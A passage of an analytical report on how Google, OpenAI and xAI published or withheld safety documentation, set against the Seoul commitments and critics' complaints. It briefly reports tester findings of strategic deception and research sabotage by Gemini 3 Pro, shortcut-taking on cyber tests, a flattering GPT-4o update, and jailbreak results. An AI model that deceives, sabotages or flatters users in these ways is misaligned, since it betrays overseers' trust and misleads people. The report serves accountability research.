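Stein-Perlman also objected that other companies did far worse. He thought Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, with Meta and xAI a long way behind. That may well be true, and PauseAI UK did not really dispute it. Its director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was concerned about other apparent violations and had chosen Google because DeepMind is in London. British politicians also have more influence over a company with its laboratory there. One reply to Stein-Perlman added that the choice made tactical sense because Meta and xAI already had poor reputations for safety, while DeepMind's was comparatively good and few people knew about its lapse.

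These are good reasons for choosing a target, but if a company faces a protest after publishing a late report while a rival that publishes nothing does not, it may conclude that openness has no benefit. PauseAI UK also went too far in writing that Google would be "among the first to abandon" the standards, since Nolan's article on the letter describes similar behaviour by Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2025. But the letter was about Google's own promise, and other companies' failures do not excuse Google from keeping it.

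Stein-Perlman's deepest objection was to the focus on release. He thought most of the risk came from internal deployment, when a company uses a powerful model itself, perhaps for months, before anyone outside hears of it. A report timed to the public launch comes after that period. The reply was that Google had promised openness about public releases, which gave critics leverage there, and that letting the promise lapse would teach companies that they can ignore safety commitments. But critics could also have cited the Seoul commitments in a campaign about internal use, because paragraph I covers risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before and during training where appropriate. PauseAI UK's proposed definition, which ties deployment to public access, would not address the risk from internal use.

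The discussion also included a practical argument against requiring reports on the day of release. Staff might rush their tests to meet the deadline, and safety teams might put the report ahead of more useful work. One participant therefore preferred a limit of a month after release. PauseAI UK's demand was compatible with that, since the signatories had asked for "a specific timeline", not same-day publication.

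A deadline for publication also differs from a deadline for testing. If a company has finished its tests before release, as paragraph I implies, only the writing remains, and an extra month for that does little harm. If it hasn't, the extra month hides the more serious problem that the model was released before testing was finished. In the same exchange, a defender of the letter said the delay itself mattered less than the sign it gave that Google had not tested thoroughly before release and had involved no outsiders.

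Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything, and agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. He added that perhaps he just didn't care much about these particular commitments. His concession carries some weight because he was sceptical at first, but he was judging the whole record and did not say which paragraph he thought Google had broken.

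### The letter and the spirit of the commitments

The accusation is correct on the wording of paragraph VIII. Google needed to explain a government's involvement but left it out of every document on the model for five months. The lack of a deadline is a weak excuse, because reporters had asked about that involvement directly. The accusation is unproven for paragraph I, for the reasons PauseAI itself recognised. Google has a better defence on paragraph VII, whose promise of "public transparency" the letter also quoted. By June, Google had published results, some of its methods and a summary of outside findings, and the paragraph doesn't require it to publish everything.

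The argument that Google violated the spirit of the Seoul commitments is stronger and applies to both paragraphs. Companies made the commitments so that governments and the public would not have to take safety claims on trust. Google released the model to the public first, gave the UK AISI access at some point afterwards, and disclosed that order only when a magazine asked about it. Each step is consistent with some reading of the text, but together they left outsiders relying on Google's word during the weeks when an independent check would have been most useful.

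The signatories' phrase "breach of trust with governments" is harder to support, because the government did not complain. Clark had two chances in July to say that Google had let the government down, and both times she welcomed the company's new framework instead. The parliamentarians could speak for themselves and for members of the public who had expected more from the Seoul promises, but not for the ministers who had negotiated them.

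## Did Google change its documentation after the letter?

Google has published safety documents sooner and in more detail since the letter, but it did not fully meet any of the three demands across the Gemini 3 series. In November 2025, less than three months after the parliamentarians wrote, it released Gemini 3 Pro and its model card on the same day, and it published a separate report on dangerous capabilities that month. Part of the improvement follows a plan Google announced in April 2025, before the letter.

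The table compares PauseAI UK's three demands with what Google did for the Gemini 3 models, which it released from November 2025 to September 2026.

| Demand | What Google did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count public access as deployment | Reported on Gemini 3 Pro while still calling it a preview, but did not define deployment in the card or the report | Met in practice for one model |
| Publish a timeline for safety reports | Published cards close to launch, without committing itself to do so | Not met |
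| Name testers and agencies for each release, with test dates | Named three groups in a blog post, without dates | Partly met |

### Four releases and their dates

Four releases show the pattern. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each Google's strongest model at launch, Gemini 3.5 Flash is a smaller and cheaper model, and Gemini 4 Argon is the flagship that Google announced in September 2026. Google DeepMind's index gives the date each model card was last updated, so a card existed by that date but may have appeared earlier.

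| Model | First outside access | First card | Separate safety report | External testers | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | Yes, November 2025 | In every risk area, without names or dates | No mention |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | By 19 February 2026 | No | No mention | No mention |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | By 19 May 2026 | No | No mention | No mention |
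| Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September 2026, for selected security specialists | By 13 October 2026 | Yes, October 2026 | Sections on external testing; names and dates unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google dates both the card and the model to November 2025. According to someone who saved an early copy, Google posted the card on 18 November, hours before the model's release, then withdrew it for a time. The public had waited 22 days for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

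Sources disagree on whether Google published a safety card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. During launch week, the newsletter handyai reported in *Model Drop* that it had not, but Google's index contradicts this. The newsletter is a weak source, and it also criticised Google for not disclosing classifications under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy.

Google gave outsiders access to Argon in stages. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's announcement of 30 September, described the model as "rolling out soon". According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, the first users were trusted cyber defenders in a Google programme called Fairwind, with paying customers to follow and a wider release after that. Google published its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, the date the index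 lists for the card. Under the signatories' definition, the card was late only if Google gave ordinary customers access before that date. The delay between the security specialists' access and the card matters less, because a restricted trial with vetted users can fairly be called "experimental".

### A report on a preview

Google had defended the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. But it published the card and dangerous-capability results for Gemini 3 Pro while that model was still labelled a preview. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which the index dates to 17 December 2025, came a month later and still used the name "Gemini 3 Pro Preview".

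Google also described its testing in terms that fit the first demand. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says Google runs its dangerous-capability tests for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model" and assesses later versions again if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Under that rule, Google could hardly have relied on Gemini 2.0's test results when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users.

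Three months later, however, Google went back to its earlier description. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that Google tests "at a fixed cadence" and after a significant jump in capability, relying on a "safety buffer" between rounds. The two accounts are compatible if every new leading model counts as a jump, but neither document says so.

The Gemini 3 Pro report is clearer than the 2025 documents about whether testing came before release. Google wrote that it had judged the model acceptable for deployment based on internal and external test results, which implies that the tests came first. It gave no dates for the tests, so outsiders still have to take Google's word for the order.

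### What readers can learn from the documents

The Gemini 3 Pro report runs to 25 pages, about twice the space that Google had given these tests in its June 2025 technical report. The extra space allows more detail, as in the section on cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's benchmark, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google disclosed that the model had found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. That score put the model above the alert threshold. Google had also developed 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, because it expected the existing ones to become too easy for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the harder challenges, which Google took as confirmation that the model had not reached the critical level.

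Google also reported its first tests for harmful manipulation, a danger it had added to its framework in September 2025. It recruited 610 people online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared how much each group's opinions changed and how willing its members were to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

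Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro much less space, although some of the model's results were more notable. Google wrote that it had run a full evaluation. The model's average score on AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, further above the human benchmark of 1. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of whether a model can work out details of the setting it runs in, none of which an earlier model had solved consistently. Google summarised the results in a table of about a page and a half. In the entry on cyberattack, it reported "an increase" but not the number of challenges solved.

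Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, but that report predates Gemini 3.1 Pro by three months and cannot contain its results. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had run the tests but published only a quick summary.

Google's safety documentation for its smaller models relies on its documentation for larger ones. In the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), Google argued that the model had no meaningful new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro and was therefore unlikely to reach any critical level. It ran additional tests only for cyberattack and reported its conclusion without figures. For risks and safeguards, the card refers readers to the 3.1 Pro card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. By September 2026 Google had changed the baseline again, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on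 an evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

This reasoning becomes riskier with each successive upgrade, because each step depends on Google's own judgement that nothing important has changed. On its *Frontier safety* page, Google invited readers to see "the full results" of its evaluations in its safety reports. At the end of July 2026, eight months after Gemini 3 Pro was released, the page listed only that model's report.

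Google reversed the trend with Argon, publishing a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) in his newsletter, thezvi. The company reported that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching Google's critical levels for cyberattack and for help with biological weapons. It also added three assessments: how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind, whether its models might escape human control, and how Argon tends to behave when its instructions and incentives diverge. The first addresses the risk from a company's own use of its models, which Stein-Perlman had accused the letter's supporters of neglecting.

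Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but found it frustrating, and he often could not interpret its scores. He also accused Google of switching between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. Google's choice of comparison for its Flash models in June 2025 had caused a similar difficulty.

### Testers without names

Google reported more about external testing but still withheld what the signatories had asked for. The Gemini 3 Pro report summarised outside testers' findings for all five of Google's risk areas. Testers found that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. They also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though not consistently successful at complicated sabotage. They rated its potential for nuclear and radiological misuse as moderate,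 the second of four grades.

Google attributed all of these findings to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether a given finding came from one group or several. It did name Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, but that trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro. The outside testers examined an earlier version of the model, as they had in 2025, and Google judged by its own measurements that the final version was not materially more capable than the one they tested.

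A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, explained why it matters that testers are named. Named testers could confirm the basic facts Google reports on the day of release, even if their own full reports took longer. Anonymous testers can't contradict a summary of their work without revealing their role.

Google named some of the outside organisations that had tested its models in a blog post three weeks after it released Gemini 3 Pro. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote on 11 December that Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" had tested Google's models, including Gemini 3. They also wrote that Google had worked with the UK AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models".

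This partly meets the third demand and the requirement in paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments for a general explanation of government involvement. But Isaac and Larter did not link any group to a finding, give any test dates or state that the UK AISI had tested Gemini 3 in particular. The institute's history of testing Google's best models also does not show that it gets them before the public does, since it received Gemini 2.5 Pro after the public release.

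The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, and one on working with other third parties. Google met the third demand for Argon only if it names the groups and dates their tests in those sections. When it announced the model, Google said it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express. On one reading of the Seoul commitments, the US government is Google's home government.

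Google can name its partners when it wants to. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outsiders would test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions that Google could not see. It named all four partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. However, such a trial is good publicity, and naming its partners does not reveal who examined a flagship model and found fault with it.

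### What Google had already planned

Some of these changes would probably have happened without the letter. In the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, dated 16 April 2025, Google promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", in addition to one technical report per model family. The Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025 and the Argon report both fit the promise of regular reports, although they came eleven months apart and Google never stated an interval.

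The plan also explains why the documents between full reports are thin. A company that reports fully once per model family has little to add for a model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, as Bankston had warned in April 2025.

Google's promise became weaker before the parliamentarians wrote. When Google updated the card on 9 May, it kept the introduction's sentence about one technical report per family but removed the one about regular reports on dangerous capabilities. Google may have thought that sentence unnecessary once the card included results on dangerous capabilities. By requesting a timeline, the signatories were partly asking Google to restore and sharpen a commitment it had made four months earlier.

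Three improvements go beyond the April plan:

- Google published the Gemini 3 Pro card on the day of release.
- It reported dangerous-capability results for a preview within the month of its launch.
- It named outside testers in a publication of its own.

The first two have a plausible cause other than the letter. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro had already embarrassed Google in the spring, and the company had begun to document individual versions promptly. It issued the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August, four weeks before the letter. Deep Think also gave Google a practical reason to test and report more carefully. Google later disclosed that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, though further analysis showed that it hadn't.

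The evidence that the letter had an effect is strongest for the third, Google's naming of the three groups. Google first gave the names when TIME asked about the letter, and Isaac and Larter listed the same groups in December. Google lost nothing by repeating the names once they were in the press. The letter probably led to the disclosure, but Google then used the disclosure to advertise a partnership and left it out of the safety documents.

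Google didn't mention critics when it explained the changes. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, it said it had added information on training data, distribution and intended uses to give developers "deeper insights". In the Argon report, according to Mowshowitz, it attributed the expansion to rapid advances in AI capabilities, which it thought required "greater transparency and accountability to the public". The second reason is close to what the signatories had argued, but Google would have had the same reason without them. California's SB 53 had also been in force for nine months when Google announced Argon.

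### The British government's response

Google answered the letter through journalists. Its August 2025 statement to TIME defended the company's record and, as TIME reported it, did not address the requests for a definition of deployment or for a timeline.

In July 2025, the British government declined to say whether Google had kept its Seoul promises. After the letter, the government's institute, the UK AISI, signed a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, which the December post announced. It adds joint research to their work on testing, covering how to monitor models' reasoning, models' emotional effects on users, and AI's effects on the economy. Google agreed to share access to its models, data and ideas, and both sides plan joint publications.

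The institute may learn a great deal from the agreement, but Isaac and Larter did not mention any duty to provide models before release or to publish test results. As they described it, the agreement gives Parliament and the public no new right to information. A month later the government was still keeping the institute's pre-release testing confidential. Google and the government could both answer the signatories' question about who tests what, and when, but neither had done so for Gemini 3.

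During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who was science secretary when the letter came out, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. According to TIME, reports in February 2025 indicated that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. In October 2025 the government still described the institute's testing as voluntary, so the requirement Kyle had promised did not yet exist.

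Such a law would have done more for the signatories than their letter could. Google would have had to share its tests however it labeled a release, and ministers would have had to decide whether it had complied, which they avoided doing over Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the letter came out, Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that it was time to replace company pledges with "real regulation".

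## How did OpenAI answer critics, including its former staff?

OpenAI gave critics the document they wanted for only one of three disputed releases, Deep Research, and published that system card on the date it had given them. When critics found that the system card for o1 described a different version of the model, an employee explained the discrepancy on social media. OpenAI refused to write a card for GPT-4.1, then published some of the model's test scores a month later without mentioning the complaints.

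A few of the critics who had worked at OpenAI described things outsiders could not have seen, such as a safety team running short of computing power. But most of what former employees said about missing documents came from the public record.

| Model | Complaint | OpenAI's reply | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, released 5 December 2024 | The card gave results for a different version | An employee's posts; no substantive official answer by 13 December | A card on release day |
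| Deep Research, launched 2 February 2025 | No card | A card would come when cheaper subscriptions got access | A card on 25 February |
| GPT-4.1, launched 14 April 2025 | No card | It was "not a frontier model" | Some test scores on 14 May |

### The o1 card and the wrong version

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it answers. The company published the system card with the model, so the document was on time. In the card, however, o1 often scored worse than o1-preview, the trial version that customers already had. Dylan Patel, who analyses the chip industry, asked online what OpenAI had done to make the model worse.

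An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished. This copy followed instructions less well than the released o1. Roon wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't explained this better. When another user asked why the company didn't test the current version and revise the system card, he said progress was so fast that staff had to write more system cards. According to *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a forum post from the following week, he gave this reason "unironically". He added that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

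Roon was trying to reassure people who had heard that the new model was worse, but his answer makes the safety results less reassuring, because a weaker version may fail at dangerous tasks that the released one can do. Zvi Mowshowitz made this argument at length in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. His first draft treated the figures as o1's, and he had to rewrite it when he learned they weren't. On 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results described the released model, but he had no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December.

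He wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final model when he contrasted OpenAI's flat results with METR's stronger ones, which showed o1 doing about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI disclosed in the card. The gap may therefore come partly from how hard each team worked to get the best out of the model. METR's scores rose significantly once it adapted its software to o1. Even then, it judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly.

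In the card, OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for cyberattacks and for acting autonomously. Its rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. Mowshowitz thought the real o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas, but a high one would have surprised him. So OpenAI probably did not release a model that its own rules prohibited. But readers could not confirm that from the published results, and the same shortcut with a stronger model could hide a high rating.

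### Deep Research and the $200 threshold

OpenAI first offered Deep Research to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan, two days after publishing a system card for o3-mini. The tool ran on an early version of o3, a larger, stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released or documented.

Mowshowitz, in *We're in Deep Research* (2025), complained that there was no system card, no discussion of red-teaming and no public explanation of why these were missing. He thought the omissions went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. He also argued that if OpenAI had such a capable research tool, it should have used it in its safety tests of o3-mini, because a person trying to misuse o3-mini could soon use both.

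Some of the concern came from Deep Research's scores. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, while the best model ten days earlier had scored 8.3%. The jump overstates the progress, since the exam's writers had picked questions that earlier models failed, and Deep Research could search the web. But it was large enough that people wanted to see the safety results.

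Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI before leaving a few months earlier, was also disappointed. OpenAI had said at launch that it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" over the coming weeks. Brundage asked whether this meant the company had run automated tests but no red-teaming yet. He accepted the case for releasing a product in stages, but said that didn't mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

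In a formal statement to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said that it had tested the early version of o3 before launch and rated it a medium risk, that it had done extra tests on the tool's web browsing, and that it would publish a system card when subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan got access. Mowshowitz also reported that, as a general rule, OpenAI would test a model before even a limited release but believed it had to publish safety information only when a new model reached Plus users, free users or developers.

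This rule is clearer than Google's "experimental" label because outsiders can tell when publication is due. It is still a poor rule, because a high price limits the number of users but does little to keep out the few who would use a model for serious harm. As Mowshowitz pointed out, anyone could pay $200, and a determined person could open several accounts.

OpenAI followed the rule exactly. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to the system card on 25 February and noted that Plus subscribers were getting deep research that day for $20 a month. The card came out 23 days after Pro users got the tool, or 22 by TIME's count. The *Deep research System Card* (2025) rated the tool medium risk in all four categories, including cyberattack and autonomy, where OpenAI had rated o1 low. By OpenAI's own ratings, Pro users had therefore spent three weeks with a riskier tool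 than o1, while the public knew only that the underlying model was "Medium risk" overall.

OpenAI partly answered Brundage's question. Its web page for the card lists external red-teaming among the work it did before "releasing" Deep Research, but doesn't make clear whether that means the Pro launch or the Plus launch. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it had done its safety testing before launching the tool to Pro users. If so, it could have published most of the results at that point.

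The critics deserve little credit for the card's publication. *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, a petition with 15 supporters, is labeled "Victory" on its page, but it asked for immediate publication. OpenAI instead followed a plan the petition's text already mentions, which was to publish the card when Plus users got access. The critics more likely got OpenAI to state that plan. At launch, OpenAI had said only that Plus access would probably come in about a month, and it told Mowshowitz about the card after he asked.

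### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

Under the rule OpenAI had described in February, GPT-4.1 should have had a card. Mowshowitz had said that giving developers access to a model was one of the events that would trigger publication, and he had reported no exception for models below the frontier. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 April 2025. The next day, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo confirmed that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

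In December, a reader of Mowshowitz's o1 post had guessed that OpenAI would not announce an end to system cards. The reader thought the announcement would bring bad press, while a poor card full of outdated results would probably escape criticism. OpenAI did get bad press in April, and it offered a longer defence a month later.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave that defence on 14 May, the day the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that the model "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting" and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He concluded that the safety considerations, "while substantial", differed from those for frontier models.

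The point about new ways of interacting is reasonable. Deep Research could browse the web and run code, which created risks the underlying model alone did not have, such as malicious instructions hidden in web pages. GPT-4.1 mostly did what GPT-4o already did, but better and faster.

OpenAI reported in its card for o3 that the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack or AI self-improvement. If GPT-4.1 is weaker than o3 in all three areas, it must be below the threshold too. But OpenAI released o3 and its card on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so on launch day outsiders could compare GPT-4.1 only with the early o3 in Deep Research.

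Heidecke also claimed only that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in "intelligence", a general term. OpenAI had designed GPT-4.1 for developers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025), the model beat GPT-4o by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Coding skill is relevant to cyberattacks. OpenAI could have supported Heidecke's argument by publishing both models' results on its cyber tests side by side.

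Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, who had also criticised Google's card, disagreed. He told TechCrunch that the improvements made a report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. Woodside was comparing the model with its predecessors, while Heidecke was comparing it with OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI can reply that a weaker model adds little danger when people can already use o3.

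That reply works only if GPT-4.1 is no easier to misuse than o3, and a less capable model can still comply with harmful requests more readily. There is some evidence that GPT-4.1 did. OpenAI's own figures show that it resisted a set of published attacks less well than o3. *GPT-4.1 Alignment Concerns*, an unsigned news item and so a weak source, reports that the testing company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found GPT-4.1 more likely than GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI attributed this to the model's strong preference for explicit instructions.

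Heidecke's argument is therefore good for the part of a system card on dangerous capabilities but poor for the part on a model's behaviour. He conceded that the safety considerations were substantial, which is a reason to publish something about them.

### What the Safety Evaluations Hub contains

OpenAI did publish something on behaviour the same day. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) is a web page where readers can compare the company's models on four types of test:

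- whether a model refuses requests for content that OpenAI prohibits, without also refusing harmless ones;
- whether it resists jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around its safety training;
- how often it makes factual errors;
- whether it follows OpenAI's own instructions when those of a developer or user conflict with them.

The Hub covers GPT-4.1. The table gives the scores that eWeek reported in May 2025, on a scale where 1 is best.

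| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Answers that an automated grader did not judge unsafe | 0.99 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | Resistance to attack prompts that human testers had written | 0.96 |
| StrongReject | Resistance to the most effective tenth of known attack techniques for each prompt | 0.23 |
| SimpleQA | Correct answers to short factual questions, without web access | 0.40 |
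| PersonQA | Correct answers to questions about people, without web access | 0.63 |

The StrongReject score is the most useful to critics. GPT-4.1 almost always refused plain requests for prohibited material, but it usually failed against the best attacks in the academic literature. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI was replacing with GPT-4.1 mini for ChatGPT users, had done better on the same test. Developers had been building on GPT-4.1 for a month before OpenAI published these figures on the Hub.

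A system card contains much more than the Hub. OpenAI's cards for o3 and Deep Research include its assessments of dangerous capabilities, and the Deep Research card also describes external red-teaming and the safeguards OpenAI added. The Hub covers only text and has nothing on weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI called the Hub's results a "subset" and a "snapshot", and told readers to consider them together with each model's system card and capability assessment. It also wrote that the Hub's tests "are included in our system cards". GPT-4.1 has no system card, so readers can't make that comparison for it, and the statement about the tests wasn't true of it.

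The Hub does have one advantage over a system card, which describes a model at launch. OpenAI promised to update the Hub for major model changes, according to Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*. This matters because companies often alter a model after release. In late April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and praised dangerous ideas.

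OpenAI described the Hub as part of a company-wide effort to communicate "more proactively" about safety, and did not tie it to any criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presents the page as a response to claims that OpenAI doesn't take safety seriously, but cites no OpenAI source for this. Wiggers listed the complaints of the period without saying that they had caused the launch.

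The timing suggests that the GPT-4.1 dispute probably had some influence on the Hub. OpenAI launched the Hub a month later, on the same day that it gave the model to ChatGPT users and Heidecke defended the missing card. But OpenAI was also facing complaints about rushed testing and the flattering update, and a page that compares many models is an odd remedy for one missing card. The complaints about GPT-4.1 probably affected when OpenAI launched the Hub more than whether it built one.

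OpenAI's later practice is closer to what the critics wanted. In May 2026 it published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which has sections on jailbreaks and conversations about mental health, for a model whose name suggests it is designed for quick answers. By late October 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site also listed addenda for updates to existing models. No evidence links this change to the GPT-4.1 dispute. SB 53 was also in force by then, so the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex that year was about the law.

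### What former employees knew

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known argument about GPT-4.1 when he told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's "main tool for transparency", but that no law requires them and each company decides whether and when to publish one. The article also reported that OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability before the 2023 British AI summit, and had said before the 2025 Paris summit that they give valuable insights into a model's risks.

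Neither statement is a promise to publish a card for every model. The White House commitment still comes closest to one, and its limited scope supports OpenAI's position on GPT-4.1. But the company had asked governments to treat its cards as evidence that it was accountable, and it weakened that evidence by deciding case by case which models needed one.

Adler collected statements that were available to anyone, but his years at OpenAI gave him authority and a sense of which changes mattered. Commenting on OpenAI's revised safety framework in April 2025, he told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that people could disagree about whether to test fine-tuned models, which are versions with extra training for a particular purpose. He thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to ignore it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from one. Brundage also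 relied on public information when he commented on Deep Research, working from OpenAI's launch post and having to ask what testing had taken place.

The week before GPT-4.1 came out, Adler and 11 other former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety. They knew the organisation well, but they were making a prediction, not reporting that it had already cut corners.

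Jan Leike's evidence is more direct. He had helped lead Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling highly advanced AI. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the company had pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His remark about products was an opinion, but he was in a position to know that his own team was short of computing resources, a fact OpenAI had never published.

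Employees rarely speak so openly, and an open letter from June 2024 explained why. Thirteen current and former staff, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names. The letter argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they are required to disclose, and that confidentiality agreements stop the people best able to warn the public from doing so. Ordinary whistleblower protections don't solve this, because they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

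The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not punish employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. In May, after press reports but before the letter, it had told former staff that it would not enforce agreements forbidding them to criticize the company. The letter therefore did not prompt that concession, which did not give former staff the right to reveal confidential information.

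Inside knowledge can also come from a company's defenders. In the o1 dispute, Roon, a current employee defending OpenAI, provided the most informative fact, that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint.

### The senators' questions

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, four Democrats and one independent, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Washington Post had just reported that staff squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, stop enforcing agreements that silence employees, and let government agencies test its next major model before release. They also asked for documentation of how it planned to meet its White House commitments. They did not ask for incident records, which lawmakers demanded from OpenAI in 2026.

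Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered at the end of the month. He said the company followed rigorous safety procedures and had dropped the agreements. He also said the 20% of computing power OpenAI had pledged had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. This doesn't match Lawfare's account of the pledge, and it doesn't address Leike's complaint about what his team had received. As it later did with GPT-4.1, OpenAI defended itself by interpreting its promise more narrowly than critics had.

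The outcome on government testing closely matched what the senators had requested. Altman said on 1 August that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute to give it early access to the next model. The American and British institutes then tested o1 together before its release in December, and NIST, the US standards agency, published an overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The senators may have sped this up, but they probably did not start it, since Altman described the work with the institute as already under way. OpenAI mentioned consulting the two institutes in its own card for o1 but left out their results, according to Mowshowitz.

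## Did rival researchers and public rankings move xAI and Meta?

Public complaints from researchers at rival companies probably helped push xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to publish its first model card. The card came out in August 2025, six weeks after xAI released Grok 4 and five weeks after staff at OpenAI and Anthropic complained. The complaints did little to improve the quality of xAI's documents, and about a week after publishing the card, the company released a model that did not meet a limit in its own new safety framework. Meta rose in the best-known safety ranking in 2026, but its score from a year earlier would have earned it the same place.

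### The deadline xAI set itself

xAI signed the Seoul commitments, so it owed a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. It produced a draft dated 10 February. In the draft, xAI (2025) wrote that the policy would apply only to "future models not currently in development", which exempted everything the company was already building. Where a reader would look for limits, xAI had put placeholders such as "X%", each with an example in brackets. It promised an updated version within three months.

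Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that checks AI companies against their promises, published a tracker of the Seoul commitments. It concluded that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the pledge. In May the group noted that xAI had also missed its own deadline for a final safety policy. Çelebi (2025) reported the finding for Dataconomy in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, and 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* relayed TechCrunch's report.

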